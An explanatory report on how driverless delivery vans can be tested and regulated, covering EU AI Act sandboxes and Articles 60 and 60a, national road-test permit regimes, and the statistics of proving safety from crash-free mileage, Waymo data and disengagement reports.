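Article 57 of the AI Act requires the company and the authority to agree on a plan (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). During the tests, the authority gives guidance and helps identify risks. If the company can't reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the tests temporarily or permanently. Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Inspectors must take this report "positively into account" when the company later has to show that its system complies with the Act.

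A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is also safe from administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage to third parties. This protection is less useful than it seems, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market, after the sandbox has ended. It could matter more under data protection law, which applies as soon as the company films a passer-by. The data protection authority can't fine such a company either, provided the authority took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

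Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that the sandboxes will attract many companies, because participation is voluntary and companies may worry about confidentiality. A company can also gain a legal presumption that its system complies with the Act by following the EU's harmonised standards, but not by completing a sandbox.

Few sandboxes existed when companies first had to consider this. In August 2025, only Spain had one running, according to a count by Ahern cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Spain's sandbox had begun with 12 high-risk systems. Sixteen countries had not announced any plans. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the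 Act in July, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can meet it by setting up its own sandbox or by joining another country's, provided its companies get equivalent coverage.

Ahern and Marcelin both warn that companies might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. The Act requires the European Commission to adopt common rules on how sandboxes operate, and the Commission published a draft in December 2025. A separate recommendation covers regulatory sandboxes in every field, not only AI. Member states agreed on its common principles in December 2026, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), Divissenko sees the Commission's proposal for this recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation isn't binding,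 so it can't stop a country from offering easier terms.

The company with the ten vans may not yet be able to use an AI Act sandbox. For products in Section B, Article 57 applies only to the extent that the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Tests outside a sandbox

Article 60 also lets a company test among the public without joining a sandbox. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, the purpose is to speed up development and market entry while protecting the people affected. The article at first covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The 2026 amendments extended it to the products in Section A of Annex I, so it would now cover a medical device such as the Toronto kidney model if an EU hospital wanted doctors to act on its predictions.

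The procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* has these main steps:

1. The company writes a test plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The plan sets out the objectives, methods, places, people involved, duration and monitoring.
2. The authority approves the test. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
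3. The company registers the test in an EU database. Some tests for police and border authorities go into a non-public section.
4. The people who take part give informed consent.
5. Qualified staff with enough authority oversee the test. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively.
6. If a serious incident occurs, the company reports it and reduces the danger at once. If it can't, it has to suspend or end the test.
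7. The test ends within six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. It then reports the final outcomes.

An overworked authority could therefore let a risky test begin by failing to read the plan in time. Extending the test requires only a notification, so an authority with doubts about the extension must step in on its own initiative. It has strong powers to do so, including demanding information and carrying out unannounced inspections.

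The reversibility condition is easiest to apply to administrative decisions. A person can reopen an application that recruitment software wrongly rejected. A doctor can also ignore the kidney model when it wrongly predicts an obstruction, but if the doctor trusts the prediction and a surgeon operates, no one can undo the operation. The condition covers the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions", so the hospital could argue that it complies whenever a doctor is free to overrule the model, but that freedom protects patients only if doctors recognise the wrong predictions.

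Six months is also short for some tests. A 2020 World Bank study of 73 sandboxes in finance found that tests lasted from three months to two years and that more than two-thirds ran for at least a year. The authority can waive the six-month limit inside an AI sandbox, which gives a company that needs a longer test a reason to accept closer supervision.

### Whose consent counts

*Article 61* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the company to give participants clear information before they agree to a test, including its purpose, conditions, expected duration and any inconvenience it may cause. The company must also tell them that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants also receive the company's contact details, the test's registration number and a dated copy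 of their consent.

As an exception, the police may test without people's consent where asking for it could make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

These rules work for tests on patients or job applicants, whom the tester can identify in advance, but they work poorly for tests on a street. The Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, and defines a subject as a person who participates in it. A shopkeeper who agrees to unload the vans is arguably a subject, but a cyclist who rides past one has not chosen to participate.

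If the cyclist counts as a subject, the company can't lawfully test on a public road, because it can't get consent from everyone in advance. It is more plausible that the cyclist doesn't count, since the EU has added an article specifically to allow tests of vehicles. But then the company needs no consent from the people it is most likely to injure. Another condition, which requires testers to protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, would also not cover a child crossing the road.

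The EU's rules for vehicle tests therefore depend heavily on London and Danks's argument that a regulator can act on the public's behalf.

### Article 60a and the missing condition

The 2026 regulation added Article 60a for the products in Section B. It also moved machinery into that section, so an AI-controlled industrial robot now falls under Article 60a instead of Article 60.

Under Article 60a, each member state decides whether to permit such tests. A state that permits them must adopt a framework for them, alone or jointly with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. The authorities involved must cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including rules that restrict access to public infrastructure. If the van company's country adopts no framework, Article 60a gives the company no new right to test, though national road law may still allow the test.

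A framework has to include most of the conditions in Article 60. Of the eleven conditions in its fourth paragraph, labelled (a) to (k), Article 60a carries over (d) to (j). The list in *Article 60a*, which its publisher checked against the EU's consolidated text, is the same. Four conditions are missing:

| Condition in Article 60(4) | What replaces it in Article 60a |
|---|---|
| **(a)** The company submits a test plan | The company and the authority must agree on a plan |
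| **(b)** The authority approves the test, if necessary by silence | The same agreement; there is no approval by silence |
| **(c)** The company registers the test in the EU database | Nothing |
| **(k)** People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs | Nothing |

The new rule on plans is stricter in one respect, because an authority's failure to answer doesn't count as agreement. But a more important safeguard is lost, since Article 60a lets a company test a system among the public even if its outputs can't be effectively reversed and disregarded, which Article 60 prohibits.

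The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give no reason for the omission. The most likely reason is that the condition would have prohibited most of the tests the article is meant to allow. Braking after a van wrongly accelerates can't undo a collision that happened in between, and a drone that lands on someone can't undo the harm by taking off again.

However, the condition required that decisions could be both reversed and disregarded, and only reversal is impractical for a moving vehicle. A safety operator can disregard the software's decision by taking the wheel, if there is enough time. The EU could have kept this part of the condition for vehicles, but Article 60a instead relies on the condition that qualified people effectively oversee the test. They need the "capacity, training and authority" for their tasks, but the text does not require them to be able to stop the machine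 before it hurts anybody. The operator in Tempe had the authority to take over, but that did not prevent the crash.

A framework must also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and an authority could use this requirement to demand more safeguards. For the vans, it could require proof from tests in the yard that an operator can override the software at every permitted speed, a camera that checks whether the operator is watching, and a working emergency stop. But one country might require all three while another accepts a general promise of oversight.

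The finished van will face a more specific requirement. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system's output and interrupt its operation. Frameworks under Article 60a exist partly to let companies check whether their systems meet such requirements, so a company can begin a street test before showing that its system does. The requirements don't apply to systems in products until 2 August 2028, and they will apply to vehicles through the vehicle sector's own law.

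The drafting leaves some problems unresolved. Article 60a keeps Article 61's consent requirement, so the company has to tell a participating shopkeeper how to ask for an output to be reversed, although the van's outputs need not be reversible. The company must also supply a registration number for a test that it doesn't have to register. More seriously, tests must comply with the sector's own law, but requirements in that law "shall not affect" the article where this is necessary to enable the tests. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about which vehicle rules still apply.

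The time limit applies to vehicles too. Even with the extension, the ten vans would cover a sixth of the 1.5 million crash-free kilometres that the company needs to support its claim about crashes. It would need 60 vans to cover that distance within a year. The time limit therefore gives a company that wants statistical evidence a reason to put more vehicles on the road at once, which exposes more people to any fault the vehicles share. Article 60a itself sets no maximum fleet size.

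### What regulators and the public learn

Regulators learn less from tests outside sandboxes than from tests inside them. In a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report for each participant and an annual report on incidents, good practice and lessons from the sandbox as a whole. It must publish the annual report, or at least an abstract, online. The public can see an exit report only if both the company and the authority agree, and the Commission needs the company's agreement to read one.

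No one has to produce or publish exit reports or annual reports for tests outside a sandbox. Under Article 60, the company must tell the national authority the final outcomes, but the article doesn't specify how detailed the account must be or require anyone to pass on the lessons. Under Article 71, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see the test's entry in the EU database, unless the company agrees to wider access.

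Two companies in different countries might each find that their software misses pedestrians in reflective clothing. If both had tested in sandboxes, the second country's authority might have learned of the problem from the first country's annual report. Outside sandboxes, each result can stay with one authority. Other regulators learn least from tests under Article 60a, the quicker route to the street, because there isn't even a database entry showing that a test took place.

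Serious incidents get more attention, but where people's safety is concerned, the Act counts only a death or serious harm to health. A near miss, such as a van passing ten centimetres from a cyclist, doesn't qualify. Under Article 73, a company must report a serious incident once it has established a link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if somebody has died. A company could therefore take longer to report an injury than California's regulator waited for the full Cruise video.

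A national framework could fix much of this by requiring near-collision reports, complete recordings within a day and a public summary after each test. The summary would need some protection for trade secrets, but a description of a failure rarely has to include the code that caused it.

### Road-test permits

In practice, driverless vehicles fall mainly under national road law. Some of these laws require companies to qualify for each stage of testing, whereas Articles 60 and 60a don't require evidence from a sanitized environment before a street test.

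California requires separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, and a company must obtain them in that order. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published a draft of what became its 2026 rules. The draft proposed a minimum distance at each testing stage of 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres) for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. The state had previously barred vehicles of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more from its testing programme.

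The ten vans would cover 50,000 miles in about 80 working days. If they crashed as often as human-driven vans, they would have an 85% chance of finishing without a crash. If they crashed ten times as often, they would still have a 20% chance. The minimum distance ensures that a company has some experience before it removes the operator, but it can't show that the vehicles are safe. A requirement to encounter certain situations, such as roadworks or officers directing traffic, would be more informative than a longer distance on easy roads.

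California has also made an unusual amount of its evidence public. Before the 2026 revision, the rules required companies to report each collision within ten days and their disengagements once a year. The department published both, though the disengagement figures are hard to interpret.

The state can also narrow a permit after deployment. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had entered roadworks, but it let the company continue testing on freeways with specialists on board.

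This is close to the revisable list of permissions that *Dynamic Certification* recommends. It is also more precise than the 2023 suspension of Cruise's permit, because the department could identify a type of road and a recurring failure. Supervised tests suit this failure well because a specialist can let the car approach a closure and take over if it starts to enter.

The order also shows that a permit can prove little. Waymo's cars had already passed through the state's approval process, yet they failed to handle the kind of closures that road crews set up every day. Corrective actions after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. A regulator that accepts a repair should therefore ask for it to be tested on closures that the engineers did not use to develop it.

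**Great Britain** lets companies test on public roads without a special permit, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, can make it obey traffic law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a permit scheme for passenger services that have no driver. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the first pilots forward to spring 2026. It planned to have the full system for approving self-driving vehicles in place in the second half of 2027.

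A permit can last up to five years. For a service that resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent, which gives a city more influence than it has over an ordinary road test. The operator must also publish reports on its service, including how it protects passengers. The pilots are for carrying people, so the company's parcel vans would not qualify. Until the full system is in place, the company would need an operator for each van.

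**China** requires tests in a closed area before road tests. Under national rules that three ministries issued in 2021, a company can then test on roads that local authorities have designated, with a safety operator in the vehicle. Before it carries passengers or goods in what the rules call demonstration operation, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the roads where the service will run, without traffic violations or crashes for which its vehicle was responsible. One van would cover 1,000 kilometres in ten working days, and the threshold is much lower than the one California's draft proposed. But each kilometre is more relevant because the company must drive it on the roads it will serve.

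**Singapore** has the clearest rule about the order of test environments. Its Land Transport Authority requires a vehicle to pass an assessment on a closed circuit before trials on public roads with a safety operator. The test circuit at Nanyang Technological University includes junctions, traffic signals and equipment that simulates heavy rain.

A compulsory closed-course test protects the public from vehicles that fail at basic tasks, and a regulator can give every company the same test. But it has the same limits as other fixed tests, so Singapore's rule works best as a minimum requirement for starting road trials, with conditions on the trials to address the risks the test misses. The EU could add a similar requirement to Article 60a without waiting for agreement on how safe a finished vehicle must be, since approval rules such as the draft UN regulation cover that question.

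The table compares the EU's three routes with the four national regimes. The entry on California's data describes the rules before the 2026 revision, and the Chinese entries describe the 2021 rules.

| Regime | Environment allowed | Duration | Supervision | Consent | Data owed to the regulator | Data made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU sandbox, Article 57** | Whatever the agreed plan includes, from laboratory to street | Limited; set in the plan | Authority gives guidance and can suspend tests | Participants, in real-world tests of high-risk systems | Results, which the authority records in an exit report | Annual reports or abstracts; exit reports if both sides agree |
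| **EU, Article 60** | Real-world conditions | Six months, plus up to six | Company's qualified staff; authority can inspect | Participants, with an exception for police | Plan, registration, serious incidents and final outcomes | Nothing by default |
| **EU, Article 60a** | Real-world conditions, where a member state has adopted a framework | Six months, plus up to six | As in Article 60, but outputs need not be reversible | Participants; passers-by probably don't count | Agreed plan, serious incidents and final outcomes | Nothing, unless the national framework requires it |
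| **California** | Public roads within approved operating conditions | Term of the permit | Safety operator first, then driverless testing | None from other road users | Collisions and disengagements | Collision and disengagement reports |
| **Great Britain, passenger pilots** | Public roads covered by the permit | Up to five years | Permit conditions; no driver needed | Licensing authority for taxi-like services; none from other road users | Set by the permit | Operator's reports on its service |
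| **China** | Closed area, then designated roads | Normally up to 18 months for road tests | Safety operator | None from other road users; passengers must be told of the risks | Six-monthly and final reports | Which roads are designated |
| **Singapore** | Closed circuit, then approved roads | Term of the authorisation | Safety operator in the first road trials | None from other road users | Accidents and data from the vehicle's recorder | Approved trial areas |

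## Analysing results from each kind of test

Suppose the vans pass every run in the yard, and then all ten drive in public without a crash for six months, the longest period the EU's rules allow without an extension. How far the company can treat this as proof of safety depends on how many chances the vans had to fail and how the tests differed from ordinary use.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a van fails a certain test with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance that the van passes once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

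(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the van stops for a dummy in 59 runs out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 5%, because a van that failed 5% of the time would have only a 4.8% chance of stopping in all 59. If the van failed once, the company would need 93 runs in total to make the same claim.

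The 95% means that a van with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every run (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that this van's rate is below the limit. To work out that probability, an analyst must also judge how likely each rate was before the test. Someone who had good reason to distrust the van beforehand should be less than 95% sure afterwards.

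As with any fixed test, the limit applies only to the scenario tested. The 59 passes may not count as 59 independent trials, because later runs add little to the first when the software and the scene are nearly identical each time. The company can avoid this by choosing the dummy's clothing, its speed and the lighting at random for each run. The limit then applies to the average over that range.

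A failure probability just below 5% would still be far too high for many scenarios. If a person steps out in front of a van once every 1,000 miles and the van fails to stop 5% of the time, it will hit 50 people per million miles. To bring the limit down to one person per million miles, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The same formula works on the road if the analyst treats each mile as a trial. Suppose the company increases each van's driving to 100 miles (160 kilometres) a day for 180 days, for a fleet total of 180,000 miles. If no van crashes, the 95% limit on their crash rate is 3 / 180,000, or about 17 crashes per million miles.

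*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 4.06 involvements in police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. The vans' limit is about four times that rate. Vans that crashed as often as these drivers would have a 48% chance of finishing the trial without a crash, and vans that crashed twice as often would still have a 23% chance.

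So the clean record rules out a very high crash rate but little else. To show that the vans crash less often than the human drivers, the company would need about 740,000 miles without a crash, or two years of driving every day. To show the same for crashes that injure somebody, which human drivers have at a rate of 1.49 per million miles, it would need about two million miles without one, or five and a half years of driving.

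A small sample can also make a good system look bad. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 3% more often than human drivers. That result came from two crashes in about 560,000 miles, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there, and the company reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its estimate for human drivers.

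### Deaths, and the miles that only deployment supplied

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to deaths. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles did no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

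Even that is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the vehicles were as dangerous as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the vehicles were safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

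Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in their first calculation. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They were in about 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, compared with about 58 for human drivers. But Waymo says it still doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

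These are strong results, and the independent IIHS study is consistent with them. Using data from 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

However, most of the evidence came after Waymo had decided to deploy. The cars in the IIHS study had covered about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the 271 million came later, when Waymo was running a public taxi service in several cities. Waymo describes the crash data as a retrospective check and says it uses other methods to judge whether a new version is safe enough to release. A company waiting for permission to deploy can't collect evidence on this scale, and it can't rely on Waymo's, since a different vehicle with different software could have a very different crash rate.

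### Easy routes, rare cases and new software

The 180,000 miles may not resemble the miles the vans will drive later. If only 5% of them were in the dark, the company has 9,000 miles of evidence about night driving, and completing those without a crash is compatible with a rate of up to about 330 crashes per million miles. The company can address this by reporting results separately for each type of road, weather and lighting, which gives the context that London and Danks want alongside any mileage figure. However, each group then covers fewer miles, so the upper limit on its crash rate is looser.

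Another remedy is to adjust the human benchmark. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense parts of cities, where people crash more often, so the company weights the benchmark by how many miles its own cars drive in each area. It can't adjust for time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

The season of a trial also matters. Zhao and colleagues give the example of using summer results to predict the crash rate in the following winter. If frost triggers a fault that all ten vans share, a trial from April to September would never reveal it, however many miles the vans drove.

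For rare situations, the analyst should count encounters instead of miles. The vans would meet only about 29 police officers directing traffic in the whole trial, so even a perfect record would leave about as much doubt as a year in shadow mode. The company can add cases in the yard or in weighted simulation, but these cover only the gestures somebody thought to include.

Software changes during the trial also weaken the evidence. If the company installs a new version on day 120, only 60,000 of the 180,000 miles belong to the software it wants to deploy, and from those miles alone the limit rises from 17 to 50 crashes per million miles. Freezing the software avoids this but leaves smaller faults unrepaired until the trial ends. If a dangerous fault forces a repair and a new count, the company should report both periods, because discarding the first would remove the failure from the record.

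The case for counting miles driven with old software depends on how sure testers are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much it depends on this, using an example in which a developer replaces a vehicle's software. Their imaginary tester is already 90% confident, before any road test, that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. On cautious assumptions, before the replacement, this tester needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

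| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last case, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the tester had strong grounds for trusting the old design but has only a fairly good guess about the new one. Even a 1% doubt adds more than a quarter to the mileage.

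Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyse. This is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service as a whole has affected safety, but it doesn't test the latest release. Recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, but a fault introduced last month would still barely alter the average.

### Crashes that the safety operator prevented

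To find out which crashes a safety operator prevented, engineers can replay each takeover in simulation without the operator. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this:

1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and simulate what it would have done over the next few seconds. They use the version that was running at the time, because later versions have benefited from the lessons of that takeover.
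2. They check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anybody else.
3. If so, they replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The third step is necessary because the recording shows only how people reacted to the operator's driving. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In a simple replay, the car behind hits the slowing car, although in reality its driver would probably have slowed too.

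Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all of them driven in 2019 with an operator on board. It found 47 contacts, from serious collisions to a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Of these, 27 occurred only in simulation, because an operator had prevented them on the road, and two of the real ones would have been more severe if the operator hadn't acted. Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

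The operators also prevented some kinds of crash far more often than others. Of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, 14 were simulated, compared with only two of the 16 rear-end collisions. An operator can brake for a lorry that runs a stop sign, but can do little about a driver who hits the car from behind. This makes a supervised trial look safer than it should, because collisions between crossing or turning vehicles account for about 24% of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, and rear-end collisions for only 5%. A developer could truthfully say that most of its crashes were minor rear-end collisions, even though its operators had been preventing the dangerous ones.

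The method is limited because its results depend on a model of how other people behave. Waymo used its own models, which produced a single reaction to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary enough to affect whether there is a crash. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Another Waymo document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says the company uses closed-course tests to check assumptions such as how hard the simulated car can brake. It lists predicting how people would have reacted as a separate difficulty, and closed-course tests help little with that.

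The van company should therefore run each replay with a range of reaction times and report the number of contacts for both quick and slow drivers. It should also give the recordings to the regulator, because the company has an obvious interest in assuming that everyone else would have avoided the van.

### Finding a fair human comparison

To conclude that the vans are safer than human drivers, the analyst needs to know how often human drivers have the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. The choice of human crash rate can make a large difference to the comparison. Waymo and the IIHS both report that Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their underlying figures differ widely.

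| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| IIHS analysis, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in period and place, but much of it probably comes from definitions. Waymo counts every crash in which somebody alleges an injury. It also raises the figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes, and weights it towards busy areas. The IIHS researchers left the human drivers' figure unadjusted and instead removed Waymo's minor incidents, including some in which a person complained of pain but left the scene.

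Each analysis treats Waymo and human drivers fairly consistently. Combining Waymo's count of its own crashes from the first row with the human rate from the second would give a reduction of only 55%, while the reverse combination would give 93%.

The correction for unreported crashes matters because developers report almost all crashes and ordinary drivers don't. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Omitting the correction makes driverless vehicles look worse than they are compared with human drivers, while too large a correction makes them look better. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, its human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo's advantage would remain, but a smaller one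 might disappear. Waymo acknowledges that the national figure may not fit the cities where it operates.

The IIHS researchers chose the other remedy. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded cases such as scrapes in car parks and judged 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough to report. The records supported their judgement, mentioning police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable and only 16% of the others. But the method is subjective, and the researchers call it unsustainable as fleets grow.

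Crash rates can also mislead when they are compared in different units. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A developer's rate counts its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Measured against the first, a fleet with an average crash rate would appear to crash almost twice as often as other vehicles.

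The delivery vans raise a further problem because they carry nobody when unsupervised. In the IIHS data, about half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. An empty van could therefore crash as often as a human-driven one and still injure fewer people. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the van drives better. The company should report injuries to people outside the van separately.

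The operator's best comparison may be with its own human-driven vans, on the same routes and with the same cameras. That would remove most of the differences in reporting and exclude the drunk drivers who make the general human rate easier to beat. But the sample would be small, which again limits the comparison to frequent events such as hard braking.

### Disengagement counts and their replacement in California

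Disengagements are frequent, so they appeal to analysts who have no crashes to count. California's published figures were never a sound basis for ranking developers, though people used them that way. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article from a law firm, describes how a developer could improve its figures by driving on empty roads in good weather. A company might also test unfinished software near its Californian headquarters and disengage constantly, while running a smooth service in Arizona that didn't appear in the reports. The stated reasons for disengagements were little help, since one common phrase, "perception discrepancy", could mean anything from a precaution to a dangerous malfunction.

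Zhao and colleagues' more basic objection is that a disengagement depends on the operator as well as the software. A nervous operator takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one misses real danger that passes without consequence. Operators may also become more complacent as the software improves, so a falling count can reflect less attentive operators as well as better software. Nor does a falling count show that the latest version is safe, since any update can make the software worse. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning future road tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

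Waymo's replays show how little information a raw count of disengagements contains. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, so the 27 prevented contacts must have come from more than 27,000 disengagements, as Waymo broadly defines them. Those 27 were valuable evidence, but an analyst could find them only by examining what happened in each disengagement.

California has now dropped the count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Since 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the state has required different data for each stage of testing:

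- With a safety operator, developers report collisions, braking events, miles driven and certain system failures.
- Without one, they report collisions, braking events, miles driven and immobilisations, in which a vehicle gets stuck and needs a person to move it.
- At either stage, a developer must also pass on any notice from a police officer who believes that one of its vehicles broke a traffic law, normally within 72 hours.

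The mileage requirement is a clear improvement. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage data, and the IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had published enough. Braking events and immobilisations are also frequent enough for a small fleet to produce useful numbers.

California's new category of system failure is more doubtful. It covers cases where the operator takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably, so precautionary takeovers no longer count. But in ten of the 14 simulated collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, another driver had failed to give way to a Waymo car. The Waymo system had not necessarily malfunctioned, so a developer could reasonably leave such takeovers out of its reports. The change has removed a great deal of noise but may also have removed some of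 the best evidence. Requiring developers to replay takeovers near other road users in simulation, and to report those that end in contact, would recover much of that evidence.

### Four policies for the vans

Suppose the company has 180 days and can follow only one testing policy. It can keep the vans in the simulator and the yard, run the software in shadow mode while people drive, let the vans drive with safety operators, or let them drive without operators. The table assumes the best possible result under each policy.

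| Policy | Result | What an analyst could conclude with 95% confidence | What the analyst couldn't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanitized only** | 59 passes in 59 yard runs of each of 20 scenarios, after wide testing in simulation | The failure probability is below 5% in each scenario, over the conditions tested | How often the scenarios occur in traffic, or what is missing from the list |
| **Shadow mode** | In 180,000 miles, the software reads all 29 police officers correctly and detects the pedestrian in each of 3,000 encounters that reviewers check | On these routes, it misreads fewer than 10% of officers and misses the pedestrian in fewer than 0.1% of encounters | Whether it would recover from its own mistakes, how others would react to it, and its crash rate |
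| **Supervised phase** | No crashes in 180,000 miles | A van and its operator together crash fewer than 17 times per million miles | The crash rate without the operator |
| **Unsupervised phase** | No crashes in 180,000 miles | The van alone crashes fewer than 17 times per million miles in the conditions it met | Whether it is as safe as a human driver |

The sanitized policy gives the company its best evidence about particular dangers, but the analyst can't calculate a crash rate from the 20 results alone. Shadow mode provides some of the missing data, because its logs show how often each scenario occurs on the actual routes. The logs also show how often human drivers on those routes brake hard, which is a well-matched baseline for the later phases.

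The two phases with the software in control produce the same number, but in the supervised phase it describes the van and its operator together, not the van alone. Suppose the operators take over 300 times in that phase, and replays show that two of those takeovers each prevented a crash serious enough to report to the police. The best estimate for the van alone is then 11 such crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate in the IIHS study, with an upper limit of 35. The company would have good reason to keep its operators even if the trial had no crashes, but it might remove them if it looked only at the crash count.

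In the supervised phase, the company can also measure for the first time how other drivers respond to the autonomous vans. If drivers behind these vans brake hard 90 times in 180,000 miles, compared with 40 times behind the human-driven vans, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An unsupervised phase removes the doubt about the operator and shows how often a van gets stuck with nobody on board to move it. It doesn't tighten the statistical limit. If the vans were really four times as likely to crash as human drivers, the company could expect about three crashes during the 180 days, with nobody in the van to prevent them. That is a lot of harm to accept to learn that the vans weren't ready, so the company should begin this phase only when other evidence has already made such a result unlikely.

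## Combining evidence from several environments

Each of the four policies leaves a gap, so the company will probably use several and then have to combine the results into one decision about whether the vans may drive alone. In June 2026 governments adopted international rules that require manufacturers of automated vehicles to explain in writing how their evidence supports such a decision. The rules leave most of the calculations to the manufacturer. Statisticians have methods for two parts of this work, correcting a simulator with a limited number of real runs and using earlier evidence to shorten a road test.

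### From guidelines to rules

UN experts have worked for years on a "multi-pillar approach". Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level* lists the pillars as audits, simulation, track tests and real-world tests. The audits examine how the company produced the other evidence.

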